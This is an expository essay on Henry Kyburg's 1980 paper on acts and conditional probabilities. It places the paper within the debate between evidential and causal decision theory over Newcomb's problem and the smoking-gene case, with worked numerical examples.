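# Henry Kyburg's "Acts and Conditional Probabilities" (1980) and Newcomb's problem

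## Newcomb's problem and the two kinds of expected utility around 1980

Henry Kyburg, an American philosopher of probability, published "Acts and Conditional Probabilities" in the journal *Theory and Decision* in 1980. The paper is in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when the results of each choice are uncertain. It examines the probability of a state of the world given that one performs an act one has yet to choose. Kyburg distinguished an epistemic from a stochastic sense of that condition and applied the distinction to a family of puzzles that had divided decision theorists for a decade. The best known is Newcomb's problem, a choice about two boxes in which two respectable decision rules give opposite answers.

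The probability of a state S conditional on an act A, written P(S|A), is a ratio:

P(S|A) = P(S and A) / P(A), where P(A) is not zero.

P(S|A) is the share of A's probability that falls on cases where S also holds. Probabilities in decision theory are usually an agent's degrees of belief, so P(S|A) measures how confident the agent is in S, supposing that A is true.

A flawed argument against studying for an exam shows why decision theorists want this quantity. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass and also if she is going to fail, so she should not study. This is reasoning by dominance, where one act dominates another if it has the better outcome in every possible state. Her mistake, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, is to overlook that studying raises the probability of passing. The textbook *Belief, Desire,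 and Rational Choice* gives numbers for such a case. Passing is worth 1 to the student if she has studied and 5 if she has not, while failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has not. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. The quantity is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying. She should therefore study, even though not studying has the better outcome whether she passes or fails.

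Richard Jeffrey turned this kind of calculation into a general rule in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Write u for utility, a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The value of an act A is then

V(A) = P(S1|A) × u(A and S1) + P(S2|A) × u(A and S2) + …

with one term for each possible state. The older theory of L. J. Savage used unconditional probabilities, and so it applied only where the states do not depend on the acts. Jeffrey observed, as Michael Titelbaum recounts in a textbook chapter on decision theory, that people often frame real decisions in terms of states that do depend on what they do, and he worried that they might not always find a better framing. Philosophers later named his rule evidential decision theory.

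### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem. It reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone, or both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this, and knows that nothing they do now can change the contents.

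| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility is proportional to money. Jeffrey's rule gives

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

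and one box wins by a wide margin.

Reasoning by dominance instead favors taking both boxes. The million is already in the box or it is not. Since neither act can move the money, the calculation uses the same probability p that it is there for both acts. Taking one box then has an expected value of p × $1,000,000. Taking both has an expected value of p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000, whatever p is.

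The student also reasoned by dominance, and she was wrong, so a two-boxer needs to explain why the argument is any better here. Both sides agree that dominance is safe only where the states are independent of the acts. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* locates the whole dispute in which kind of independence is meant. A state S is probabilistically independent of an act A if P(S|A) = P(S), and causally independent if doing A has no influence on whether S holds. Passing the exam depends on studying in both senses. The contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent, since the agent's confidence that the million is there is 90% on the supposition of taking one box and 10% on the supposition of taking two. Someone who thinks causal independence is enough will therefore accept the dominance argument, while someone who requires probabilistic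 independence will think it repeats the student's mistake.

The two rules can conflict even when the predictor is barely better than chance. Let q be the probability that the prediction is right, again the same for both acts. Jeffrey's rule gives one box $1,000,000 × q and two boxes $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q, so it favors one box when q exceeds 0.5005. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave a more general threshold that allows the predictor to be better at foreseeing one choice than the other. He averaged the agent's confidence in a correct prediction given each of the two acts. The rules conflict when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With r at 0.001, the threshold is again 50.05%.

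Lewis used the low figure to argue that ordinary Prisoner's Dilemmas are Newcomb problems. In his version, two people in separate rooms may each take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand alone. Neither can influence the other, but if they think even slightly alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's, so the partner takes the place of the predictor. Some philosophers had declined to trust their intuitions about "goofball cases" so far from real life, and Lewis replied that Prisoner's Dilemmas are deplorably common.

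### Why people disagree

Benford (2010), who worked with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb would have taken just the opaque box, and quotes Nozick's remark that people "seem to divide almost evenly" while finding the answer obvious. Philosophers were still divided in a 2009 survey that Titelbaum cites, in which 31.4% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes and 21.3% towards taking one. By 2020 the figures were 39.0% and 31.2%, according to the *Newcomb's problem* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.

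One-boxers argue that the only aim in the story is to get money, and that nearly everyone who took one box left with $1 million while nearly everyone who took both left with $1,000. Two-boxers answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, a reply that Titelbaum traces back at least to Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978. On this view the rich one-boxers did not choose well, because their box was already full before they chose and each of them passed up another $1,000. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them to passengers in business class, who are richer than those in economy but did not get rich by flying business class.

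Nozick had already given another argument, in which a friend who wishes the agent well has seen inside the opaque box. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, so the agent knows the advice without asking. This restates the dominance argument, but it makes one-boxing look stranger, since the one-boxer must reject advice known to be sound on all the facts. The one-boxer can still reply that people who follow such advice tend to get only a thousand dollars. Neither side has an argument here that the other must accept.

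### Causal expected utility

By 1980 several philosophers had rewritten the formula for expected utility so that it would agree with dominance in Newcomb's problem. The idea goes back to a letter of May 1972. Stalnaker (1972), in *Letter to David Lewis*, proposed to replace the conditional probability P(S|A) by the probability of a conditional statement, on the ground that an agent who deliberates is comparing what will happen under each act. Gibbard and Harper developed the proposal and published it in 1978. Let A □→ S stand for "if I were to do A, S would hold". Their rule is

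U(A) = P(A □→ S1) × u(A and S1) + P(A □→ S2) × u(A and S2) + …

In Newcomb's problem, "if I were to take both boxes, the million would be there" and "if I were to take one box, the million would be there" are each true exactly when the million is there. Both statements therefore have the same probability, p, and the expected payoff of taking both boxes is $1,000 higher than that of taking one.

The result depends on how "if I were to" is read. In ordinary talk, a person might say, "If I were to take both, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the box would be empty." That reading lets the past vary with the act, and anyone who put the sentence's probability into the formula would conclude that they should take one box. Causal decision theorists rule this reading out. As Titelbaum notes, their conditionals hold the facts about the past fixed. This is reasonable if the aim is to track causal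 influence, but it means that the formula relies on a causal judgement already built into the conditionals.

Gibbard and Harper kept Jeffrey's quantity alongside their own. They called V an act's value and U its utility, the two kinds of expected utility in their paper's title. V measures how welcome it would be to learn that one will perform the act. U measures how much the act would help bring about what one wants. The two agree in most decisions, including the student's. When they differ, Gibbard and Harper held that an agent should choose according to U.

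Their formula can give the wrong result when outcomes depend on chance. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow gives an example in which someone offers a one-dollar bet on a coin toss at a price of $100. If nobody tosses the coin unless the agent accepts, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. Then "if I took the bet I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet I would lose $100" are both untrue. Each gets probability zero, so the formula gives this terrible bet a utility of zero and ranks taking it no worse than refusing.

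Brian Skyrms in 1980 and Lewis in 1981, a year after Kyburg's paper, avoided the difficulty by a different construction. They divided the possibilities according to what the agent cannot affect. Call these background possibilities K1, K2 and so on. The rule is

U(A) = P(K1) × V(A and K1) + P(K2) × V(A and K2) + …

For Skyrms, each K is a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence. For Lewis, each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the present act. The value V(A and K) is still calculated by Jeffrey's rule, using conditional probabilities, but with K held fixed. The weights P(K1) and P(K2) are now unconditional, so they stay the same whichever act the agent supposes. In Newcomb's problem the K's are a full box and an empty one, with weights p and 1 − p, and the sum is the same as the earlier one,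 in which taking two boxes came out $1,000 ahead. A coin toss is no problem, because within each K the agent can assign heads an ordinary chance.

These proposals are more alike than they look. Gallow proves that they agree under assumptions about how definite the answers to "what would happen if" questions are. According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of Ellery Eells's book on decision and causality, philosophers soon saw them as one theory, given some auxiliary assumptions. Lewis thought so too. In *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted 1988), he attributed a common idea to all the causal theorists and criticized the evidential rule for recommending an irrational policy of "managing the news". According to the same preface, their opponent Jeffrey also thought the causal answer was right, so he looked for a way to derive it from his own theory.

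### The smoking case

Many people who are inclined to take one box in Newcomb's problem lose that inclination when the case has no predictor. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking does not cause cancer, but that some people inherit a factor that makes them likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. Smokers then get cancer more often than non-smokers, but only because more of them carry the factor, which is a common cause of smoking and cancer. Tobacco companies promoted an explanation of this kind in the 1950s, when the link between smoking and cancer became public. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), a dissertation on causal decision theory, lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the well-known counterexamples to theories like Jeffrey's.

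*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the example of an agent who enjoys smoking a little and fears cancer a great deal. The utilities are 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for both, and −10 for cancer without smoking. The probability of cancer is 0.8 if the agent smokes and 0.2 if not. Under Jeffrey's rule, the expected utility of smoking is −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7 and that of abstaining is −10 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = −2, so the agent should abstain. Under the causal rule, the probability of cancer is the same number c whether or not the agent smokes. The expected utility of smoking is then 1 − 10c and that of abstaining is −10c, so smoking is better by 1.

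Here the causal answer is hard to resist. The agent either has the factor or lacks it, and giving up cigarettes would remove a sign of the factor but not the factor itself. Skyrms, whom Titelbaum quotes on a similar case, called this "a futile attempt to manipulate the cause by suppressing its symptoms." The case is also familiar. Doctors deal every day with symptoms, such as a measles rash, that indicate a disease without causing it, and nobody thinks that hiding the symptoms cures the disease. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is a forecast of the agent's choice, so it is easy to half-believe that choosing differently would have made the forecast different. That temptation is much weaker when the hidden state is a gene, because a gene is not a forecast of the choice.

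Choosing to smoke does not commit an agent to taking both boxes. Vinci (1988), in *Objective chance, indicative conditionals and decision theory*, defended a theory on which one should go on smoking and still take only the opaque box. In the smoking case, if the factor works by producing a craving, an agent who notices the craving already has evidence that she has the factor, and lighting a cigarette may add nothing to it. The two conditional probabilities would then be equal, and Jeffrey's rule would also favour smoking. Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, defended conditional expected utility on the ground that it gives the same prescriptions as causal decision theory in such cases. The figures 0.8 and 0.2 could be accurate for smokers and non-smokers in general and still be wrong for a person who knows her own cravings and is deciding whether to smoke.

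## Kyburg's argument about conditioning on one's own acts

Kyburg's theory of probability deals with this kind of gap between a general statistic and a single person. He treated a probability as a relation between a statement and a body of knowledge, the set of statements that a person accepts, rather than as a degree of belief. He took the number from what the person knows about frequencies. Suppose a doctor knows that half of all smokers carry a certain factor, and knows only that a new patient smokes. For her, the probability that he carries the factor is one half, however sure she feels.

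The same patient is also a man, a resident of some town and perhaps a marathon runner, and the factor may be more common in one of these groups than in another. The class whose known frequency sets the probability is the reference class, and the theory needs rules for picking it. Two of these rules matter for acts. The first is that if the doctor knows the frequency in a narrower class that contains the patient, and it conflicts with the frequency in the wider class, she uses the narrower one. The second is that if her knowledge of the narrower class is vaguer but doesn't conflict, she keeps the sharper figure from the wider class. For example, if she knows only that between 30% and 70% of marathon-running smokers carry the factor, this is consistent with the wider class's 50%, so she uses 50%.

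Since nobody knows most frequencies exactly, Kyburg let a probability be an interval, such as 0.45 to 0.55. In his paper *Knowledge and Uncertainty*, posted online in 2013, he proposed such intervals as a basis for decisions. He also rejected the suggestion that subjective probabilities vary too little between people to cause trouble, arguing that a small difference in some of them can produce a very large difference in others.

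When an agent is unlikely to perform an act, a tiny change in her opinions can greatly change the probabilities conditional on that act. Suppose she is nearly sure to take both of Newcomb's boxes and gives a probability of only 0.001 to taking one. If she gives 0.0009 to "I take one box and the million is there", her probability for the million given one box is 0.9. If she gives it 0.0001 instead, that probability is 0.1. She could hardly notice a difference of 0.0008 in her own opinions, yet it moves the expected value of taking one box from $900,000 to $100,000, just below the $101,000 that two boxes are worth when the predictor is right 90% of the time. An agent who takes this probability from the predictor's record avoids the problem, because the record does not depend on how likely she is to take one box.

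### Learning that one has acted

Many people would explain the P(S|A) in Jeffrey's formula as the confidence the agent would have in S if she learned that she does A. This explanation assumes conditionalization, the rule that a person who learns only E should adopt her old probabilities conditional on E as her new ones. In "Conditionalization", another 1980 paper, Kyburg denied that learning must always follow this rule.

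The reason is that new knowledge can change which reference class is the right one. Suppose a doctor knows that 90% of patients nationwide recover from some infection, and that the rate at her own hospital is either 85% or 95%. By the rules above, the vague figure for the hospital does not conflict with the national one, so a patient at her hospital has a 90% chance of recovery. If she then learns the hospital's rate, the probability changes to 85% or 95% accordingly. Conditionalization requires her current probability to be a weighted average of the two she might move to. An average of 85% and 95% is 90% only if the weights are equal, and nothing she knows makes the two rates equally likely.

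A defender of conditionalization can reply that the doctor knew her patient was in a particular hospital, so she should have said "somewhere between 85% and 95%" and waited instead of using the national figure. This is a fair reply, but every patient belongs to some narrow class about which the doctor knows almost nothing. If vague knowledge of a narrow class always overrode precise knowledge of a wide one, she would seldom have a usable probability.

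In a decision problem, "the probability of S given that I do A" can therefore refer to two different numbers. It can be a ratio of the agent's current probabilities, or the probability she would give S after adding "I do A" to her body of knowledge and finding the right reference class again. On Kyburg's theory these may differ, so an agent who wants to apply Jeffrey's formula has to decide which she means.

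### Two senses of independence

Ledwig, in *The Rationality of Probabilities for Actions in Decision Theory*, a paper for the 20th World Congress of Philosophy, describes Kyburg's proposal about acts as one of "epistemic vs. stochastic independence". Ledwig's description does not say whether to take one box or both, but one can use Kyburg's general theory to reconstruct what the distinction implies for the choice.

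On the natural reading, a state is epistemically independent of an act if adding "I do this" to what one knows leaves the state's probability unchanged. It is stochastically independent if it occurs equally often, or has the same chance of occurring, whether or not people do the act. The two kinds of independence can differ because an agent who adds "I smoke" to her body of knowledge also knows other things about herself, including what she feels and why she is tempted, and the frequency among smokers does not reflect these.

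"Equally often" and "the same chance" also differ in meaning. If an inherited factor makes people smoke, it is more frequent among smokers than among others, so in terms of frequency it depends on smoking. But a person's genes are fixed before she decides whether to smoke, so her chance of having the factor is the same whatever she decides. Stochastic independence comes close to the causal independence that two-boxers care about only if it is read as a claim about chances rather than frequencies. The choice of reading decides whether the stochastic figure favors smoking or abstaining.

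In *Powers*, Kyburg (1988) cited the 1980 paper and discussed choices where the uncertainty "may appear to be of two sorts", causal and epistemic. This contrast fits the chance reading better, but it is weak evidence about the 1980 paper, since he could have changed the contrast along with the word.

### An illustration with a thousand people

In an invented population of 1,000 people, 200 carry a factor that causes a disease, and smoking has no effect on the disease. Of the carriers, 160 smoke, as do 160 of the 800 non-carriers. The factor is then present in 50% of smokers (160 of 320), about 6% of non-smokers (40 of 680), and 20% of the whole population.

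Suppose a person in this population is deciding whether to smoke, all carriers and only carriers get the disease, and the utilities are the same as in the earlier smoking case. If her chance of disease is 50% if she smokes and about 6% if she abstains, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 and abstaining is worth about 0.06 × (−10) = −0.6, so she should abstain. If her chance is 20% either way, smoking is worth −1 and abstaining −2, so she should smoke.

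An observer who knows only that she smokes should put the probability at 50%, and Kyburg's rules agree, since the class of smokers is narrower than the whole population and its frequency conflicts with the overall 20%. The person herself may know more. Suppose that 400 of the thousand people have a craving for cigarettes, that half of these carry the factor, and that 80% of those with the craving smoke, whether they carry the factor or not. Nobody without the craving smokes or carries the factor. This yields the same totals as before:

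| | Carriers | Non-carriers | Share who carry the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, smokes | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Craving, does not smoke | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| No craving, does not smoke | 0 | 600 | 0% |

Someone who feels the craving belongs to a class of 400 people, half of whom carry the factor. The share is also half among those in the class who smoke and among those who abstain, so her probability of carrying the factor is 50% whichever she does. Smoking is worth −4 and abstaining −5, so she should smoke. Her probability is higher than the 20% for the whole population, but this does not affect her decision because it is the same for both acts.

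This result depends on self-knowledge. If she cannot tell whether she has the craving, she learns that she does by lighting a cigarette, and the figures for her are again 50% and 6%. An agent who uses the epistemic probability in Jeffrey's formula will then abstain. A causal decision theorist will find it odd that a lack of self-knowledge gives her a reason to give up smoking, since her genes are fixed either way. The chance reading of "stochastic" avoids this oddity, because her chance of having the factor does not depend on what she knows.

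There is also no frequency for people who smoke without a craving, because nobody in the population does. If a person without a craving is considering smoking out of curiosity, she has to rely on the fact that none of the 600 people without a craving carries the factor, and assume that this would still be true of a person who smoked. That seems a safe assumption, because smoking does not alter genes, but it is a causal belief that no observed frequency directly supports.

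### What intervals do to the comparison

Causal beliefs matter even for the person who feels the craving, once her probabilities are intervals. If the thousand people are treated as a sample from a larger population, the 95% intervals for the share of carriers are roughly 45% to 55% among smokers with the craving and 39% to 61% among the 80 people with the craving who abstain. The expected utility of smoking then lies between −4.5 and −3.5, and that of abstaining between −6.1 and −3.9. Because these ranges overlap, she may do either under a cautious rule that rejects an act only if its highest possible expected utility is below the lowest possible expected utility of some other act.

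More data would settle her case. Smoking is still the better choice if the two shares differ by less than 0.1, and an interval that narrow takes about 400 observations for each act. In Newcomb's problem, the extra thousand dollars outweighs a difference in the probability of the million only if that difference is below 0.001. Narrowing a frequency near 50% to an interval of that width would take almost four million observations. Nobody could plausibly establish from frequencies alone that the probabilities of the million for people who take one box and people who take both are close enough to justify taking both.

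The two-boxer's dominance argument rests on the assumption that the million has the same probability whichever act she chooses, an assumption she does not base on frequencies. She then compares the acts at each possible value of that probability. Kyburg's theory leaves room for this comparison, since he required the uncertainties people use in decisions to be compatible with ordinary single-valued probabilities. But she needs knowledge of what causes what, in addition to an interval for each act, to tell whether the same unknown probability lies behind both intervals.

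Interval probabilities also matter for choices that raise no causal question. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both preferences, because it would have to be less than one third for the first and more than one third for the second. If the probability of black is the interval from 0 to 2/3, the preferences are easier to understand, since each time people choose the bet whose odds they know. Peden (2017), in *Confirmation, Decision, and Evidential Probability*, used the urn to develop an alternative to maximizing expected utility within Kyburg's system. A theory of choice that starts from Kyburg's probabilities may therefore depart from both Jeffrey's rule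 and its causal rivals.

### Probabilities for acts one is choosing

In the 1970s, the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that a decision model should not assign probabilities to the agent's own acts. Using the conditional probability P(S|A) conflicts with this principle, because its definition divides by P(A), the probability that the agent will do act A. According to Ledwig, Savage's theory follows the principle, but Jeffrey's theory and Kyburg's proposal do not.

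Spohn's case rests partly on betting. The odds at which a person will bet are supposed to show her degree of belief, but a bet on her own act changes her reasons for doing it. Spohn would watch a certain film if someone offered him 30 marks but not if they offered 5, which shows his price but not how likely he is to see the film. He also thought it absurd to give a probability to something one can do or not do at will. When people say they are unlikely to wear shorts next winter, he took them to mean that they are unlikely to be in a situation where shorts would be best.

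Ledwig replies that this translation fails for "I am unlikely to run 100 meters in 9 seconds". Running that fast could easily be the best thing for a runner to do, as in an Olympic final, and the runner could still be unable to do it. Ledwig adds that someone who had to stake 10,000 marks on seeing the film would worry about being held up on the way, so the stake does matter. These examples show that people may well assign probabilities to succeeding at what they try. They are much weaker evidence against Spohn when success is not in doubt, as in Newcomb's problem, where picking up one box or two is very easy.

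Kyburg's theory suggests a better reply to the argument from betting. If 320 of 1,000 people smoke, an observer who knows nothing else about a person can put the probability that she smokes at 32%, whether or not anyone would bet on it. She can know this frequency too, but she cannot treat her choice as settled while she is still making it. If her body of knowledge already contains "I will abstain", adding "I smoke" makes it inconsistent, and it then yields no probability. So the knowledge she deliberates from must leave the act open. This part of Spohn's principle seems right even if one rejects the rest.

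### From the craving to the predictor

Smoking was acceptable because the agent knew about her craving, and that knowledge made her act uninformative. For the same reasoning to apply to Newcomb's problem, she would need to know something about herself that made her choice uninformative about the prediction. The usual description of the problem leaves open whether she could know such a thing.

Suppose that half of 1,000 players are inclined to take one box and half to take both. The predictor detects each player's inclination without error and forecasts that the player will follow it, and 90% of each group do. Of the 500 who take one box, 450 find the million, and of the 500 who take both, 50 do. The predictor is therefore right 90% of the time about each choice, as in the standard story. But a player who knows that she is inclined to take one box also knows that the million is there, whatever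 she does. Jeffrey's rule then gives $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for both, so she should take both.

Suppose instead that the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice within both groups, so that it also foresees which players will go against their inclination. Knowing her inclination no longer helps the player, and Jeffrey's rule favors one box, as in the standard story. The predictor's overall record is the same in both stories. Only the frequencies within the narrower classes differ, and under Kyburg's theory, a person should use those frequencies.

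Recent work supports the second story. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) treats the prediction as nearly independent of a player's other beliefs, given the actual choice, which rules out a predictor who merely detects inclinations. Not every player has to be perfectly rational, and a few unusual players may be exceptions to the problem's conditions. But the problem is not a valid test if the conditions fail for people who follow one of the decision procedures being tested. The paper also assumes that only the money from a single episode matters, which probably means that nobody plays twice. A player's evidence about the predictor must then come from other people, and she needs a reason to think that she is or is not relevantly like them.

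She may feel that her careful deliberation sets her apart. *When to take one box, when to take two* quotes the opposite view, that anyone who faces the problem has no evidence that relevantly distinguishes him. Under Kyburg's rules, a narrower class displaces a wider one only if its known frequency conflicts with the wider one's. If she knows of nobody else who has deliberated as she does, then unlike the smoker with a craving, she has no figures for people like her. The frequency in that class could be anything from 0 to 1, which doesn't conflict with the predictor's general record of 90%, so she has to use that record.

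If the probabilities in Jeffrey's formula are epistemic, the same rules support smoking for someone who knows her cravings and taking one box for someone who knows only the predictor's record. But a body of knowledge can include causal beliefs as well as frequencies, so the dispute over the boxes becomes a dispute about whether those beliefs should affect the choice of reference class. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Eells argued in his dissertation that a person can consistently maximize conditional expected utility and take both boxes. This requires the agent to know enough about the causes of her choice that the choice itself adds no evidence about what the predictor did.

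## Responses from evidential and causal decision theorists, 1980 to 2000

In 1984 Eells compared three analyses of Newcomb's problem, by Isaac Levi, Terence Horgan and Kyburg. He concluded that Levi and Horgan had not really solved it, and that Kyburg's analysis was correct if suitably elaborated and modified. Since Eells believed that a person who maximizes conditional expected utility should take both boxes, he presumably thought that Kyburg's distinction could be made to support that choice. Kyburg may not have drawn this conclusion himself in 1980, since it may depend on Eells's modifications. Kyburg published a three-page review of Eells's book in 1987.

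Few other writers on the question engaged with Kyburg so closely. Ledwig mentions Kyburg's proposal only to classify it. Spohn had stated his principle against assigning probabilities to acts three years before Kyburg's paper, and Jeffrey does not cite the paper in his later work on symptomatic acts. Teddy Seidenfeld also defended conditional expected utility in 1984, but Eells gave the most detailed defense.

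### Knowing one's own reasons

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, explains Eells's reasoning. The prediction and the choice are strongly correlated, but neither causes the other. According to a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, they must then have a common cause. This cause can influence what a rational agent does only by influencing her beliefs and desires. If she already knows her beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about the common cause from her act, and so nothing more about the prediction. Her probability that the million is there is then the same for both acts, and Jeffrey's rule favors taking both boxes by $1,000.

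The crucial premise of Eells's defense is that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that she knows they do. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), which criticizes the defense, lists this premise first among Eells's key ideas. Philosophers call the craving for cigarettes a "tickle", a feeling that reveals the common cause before the agent acts. Many common causes produce no such feeling. Eells replaced the tickle with the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which became known as a "metatickle".

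An agent who knows exactly what she believes and wants, and knows that her act follows from those beliefs and desires, can work out what she will do. The other act then has probability zero, and Jeffrey's formula requires her to divide by that probability. Eells responded by treating deliberation as a process that takes time. The agent compares the acts, notices which way she is leaning, takes this as new evidence and compares them again. He argued that her probabilities would eventually make each state independent of any act she believed had no influence on it.

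Eells's original defense also assumed that a common cause accounts for the whole correlation between its effects, so that once the cause is known, one effect carries no information about the other. Some common causes do not meet this condition. For example, when two billiard balls collide, the direction of one can be evidence about the direction of the other even for someone who knows that they collided. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober later defended the evidential theory without this assumption. They concluded that the theory depends on assumptions about rational deliberation, not about the nature of causality.

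### Jeffrey's urn

Jeffrey adopted Eells's argument in 1981 and used it to present causal decision theory as a special case of his own theory. In 1983 he proposed a test called ratifiability, under which an agent should choose an act only if it still looks best supposing she has decided on it. He later acknowledged that this test fails in some cases. By the time he wrote the chapter *Decision*, he had stopped regarding Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem.

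His reason concerns which probabilities stay fixed during deliberation. As a student moves towards deciding to study, the probability that she will study rises, but the probability that she will pass if she studies stays at 90%. Jeffrey called this constancy "rigidity". On his account, to treat A as a cause of B is to expect P(B|A) and P(B|not A) to stay the same while P(A) changes.

He argued that these probabilities would change in Newcomb's problem. He imagined an urn of tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. The agent's choice is one draw from the urn and the predictor's forecast is another. At first the agent considers every proportion equally likely, so she learns a good deal about the urn from her own ticket. The probability that the predictor has drawn a "2" is 2/3 if she draws a "2" and 1/3 if she draws a "1". This gap of 1/3 is far more than the 0.001 needed to outweigh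 the extra thousand dollars, so by Jeffrey's rule she should take one box.

As she deliberates, she becomes surer of what the urn contains and learns less from each additional ticket. Jeffrey measured her progress by a number t that starts at 0. The gap between the two probabilities is 1/(t + 3), so it falls below 0.001 once t passes 997, and from then on his rule favors taking both boxes. This happens whether she has become nearly certain of "2" tickets or of "1" tickets. The exception is when she knows from the start that the urn contains only one kind of ticket, but not which kind. The correlation then stays perfect, and taking one box remains the better choice up to the moment of decision. Jeffrey found it very hard to believe that such certainty was really possible.

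Jeffrey's urn also helps to explain an objection to Eells. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* grants that deliberation would eventually remove every correlation that the agent does not regard as causal, but denies that it would always lead her to the right act. Suppose that an agent facing the urn becomes more confident that she will take one box when that act looks better, and less confident when it looks worse. She starts out undecided and moves towards one box. Once she is nearly certain that she will take it, taking both boxes starts to look better, and her confidence falls. She settles where the two acts look equally good, and the probability that she will take one box is then about 99.9%. As Eells said would happen, her choice now gives her almost no evidence about the prediction. But she will almost certainly leave the thousand dollars behind, which a causal decision theorist considers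 a mistake.

Whether the tickle defense works depends on the model of deliberation. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger argues that an adequate account of rational deliberation leads to processes for which the defense works. The agent can start without a full description of her beliefs and desires because she reaches one by deliberating. Huttegger calls the proposal modest. It is weaker than Eells's original claim because it covers only agents who deliberate in a particular way.

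### The smoker who believes in the gene

Jeffrey's more realistic case was based on the smoking gene, a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously in 1959. In Jeffrey's version, a smoker with the bad form of the gene has a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer. With the good form, the chances are 50% and 1%. The smoker thinks it 30% likely that she has the bad form. Her probability of cancer is then 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits. With the utilities Jeffrey chose, the expected utility of quitting is 1.8 higher than that of continuing.

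If she found out which form she had, the comparison would reverse. Continuing to smoke would be better by 4.2 with the bad form and by 4.96 with the good one, since her chance of cancer would no longer depend on what she did. She can see this before taking any test. Jeffrey agreed that quitting would be foolish for someone who accepted Fisher's hypothesis.

Jeffrey denied that the smoker has a decision to make. If her genes have already set the odds of her continuing at 9 to 1 or at 1 to 1, she can't choose to make continuing or quitting certain, and her deliberation is an attempt to discover how her mind is "already made up". People who have repeatedly tried to quit may recognize this description, but it fits Newcomb's problem badly, because anyone can take one box or two. Jeffrey concluded that the problem resembles M. C. Escher's endless staircase, whose steps make sense individually but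 not together.

It is strange for a decision theorist to conclude that a person in front of the boxes does not face a real decision, because she still has to do something and the conclusion does not help her. Jeffrey's account is more convincing as an explanation of why the two rules conflict. The evidential rule stops favoring one box once the agent is sure what kind of person she is, and she may become surer as she thinks.

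### Spohn's principle and Kyburg's proposal

Jeffrey also complained that Newcomb's problem gives the agent too much information. Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice, and that 90% of the people it expects to take both boxes do take both. By Bayes' theorem, the agent's probability of taking both must then be 50%. If these figures stay fixed, she can never become more confident of either act, and so can't make up her mind.

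In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), Spohn had already criticized Jeffrey's model, and a related one by R. Duncan Luce and David Krantz, for giving acts probabilities. Spohn's principle rules out both explicit and implicit probabilities for the acts now open to an agent, but she may still assign probabilities to her past acts and to what other people do. He thought that almost everyone complied with this principle. Besides the argument about bets on one's own acts, Spohn argued that these probabilities play no part in choosing. An agent picks the act she likes best, and how much she likes it depends on what she expects to result from it, not on how likely she is to do it.

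In the congress paper, Ledwig first uses the principle to rule out Skyrms's, Jeffrey's and Kyburg's solutions to Newcomb's problem. Ledwig argues that causal theories such as Lewis's still need a logic and a probability theory for their conditionals. This leaves only Spohn's own solution, which is to take both boxes.

Ledwig then rejects the principle, partly because it assumes that agents fully control their acts. Spohn defended this assumption as a simplification, and Ledwig replies that a simplification is acceptable only if it loses no relevant information. A marksman may miss a moving target 100 meters away even in perfect light and with perfect concentration. Ledwig later argued in *The no probabilities for acts-principle* (2005) that the principle is best understood as a claim about acts that the agent can perform now. On this reading, some of the earlier counterexamples no longer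 apply, because they concern what someone will do next winter or next year.

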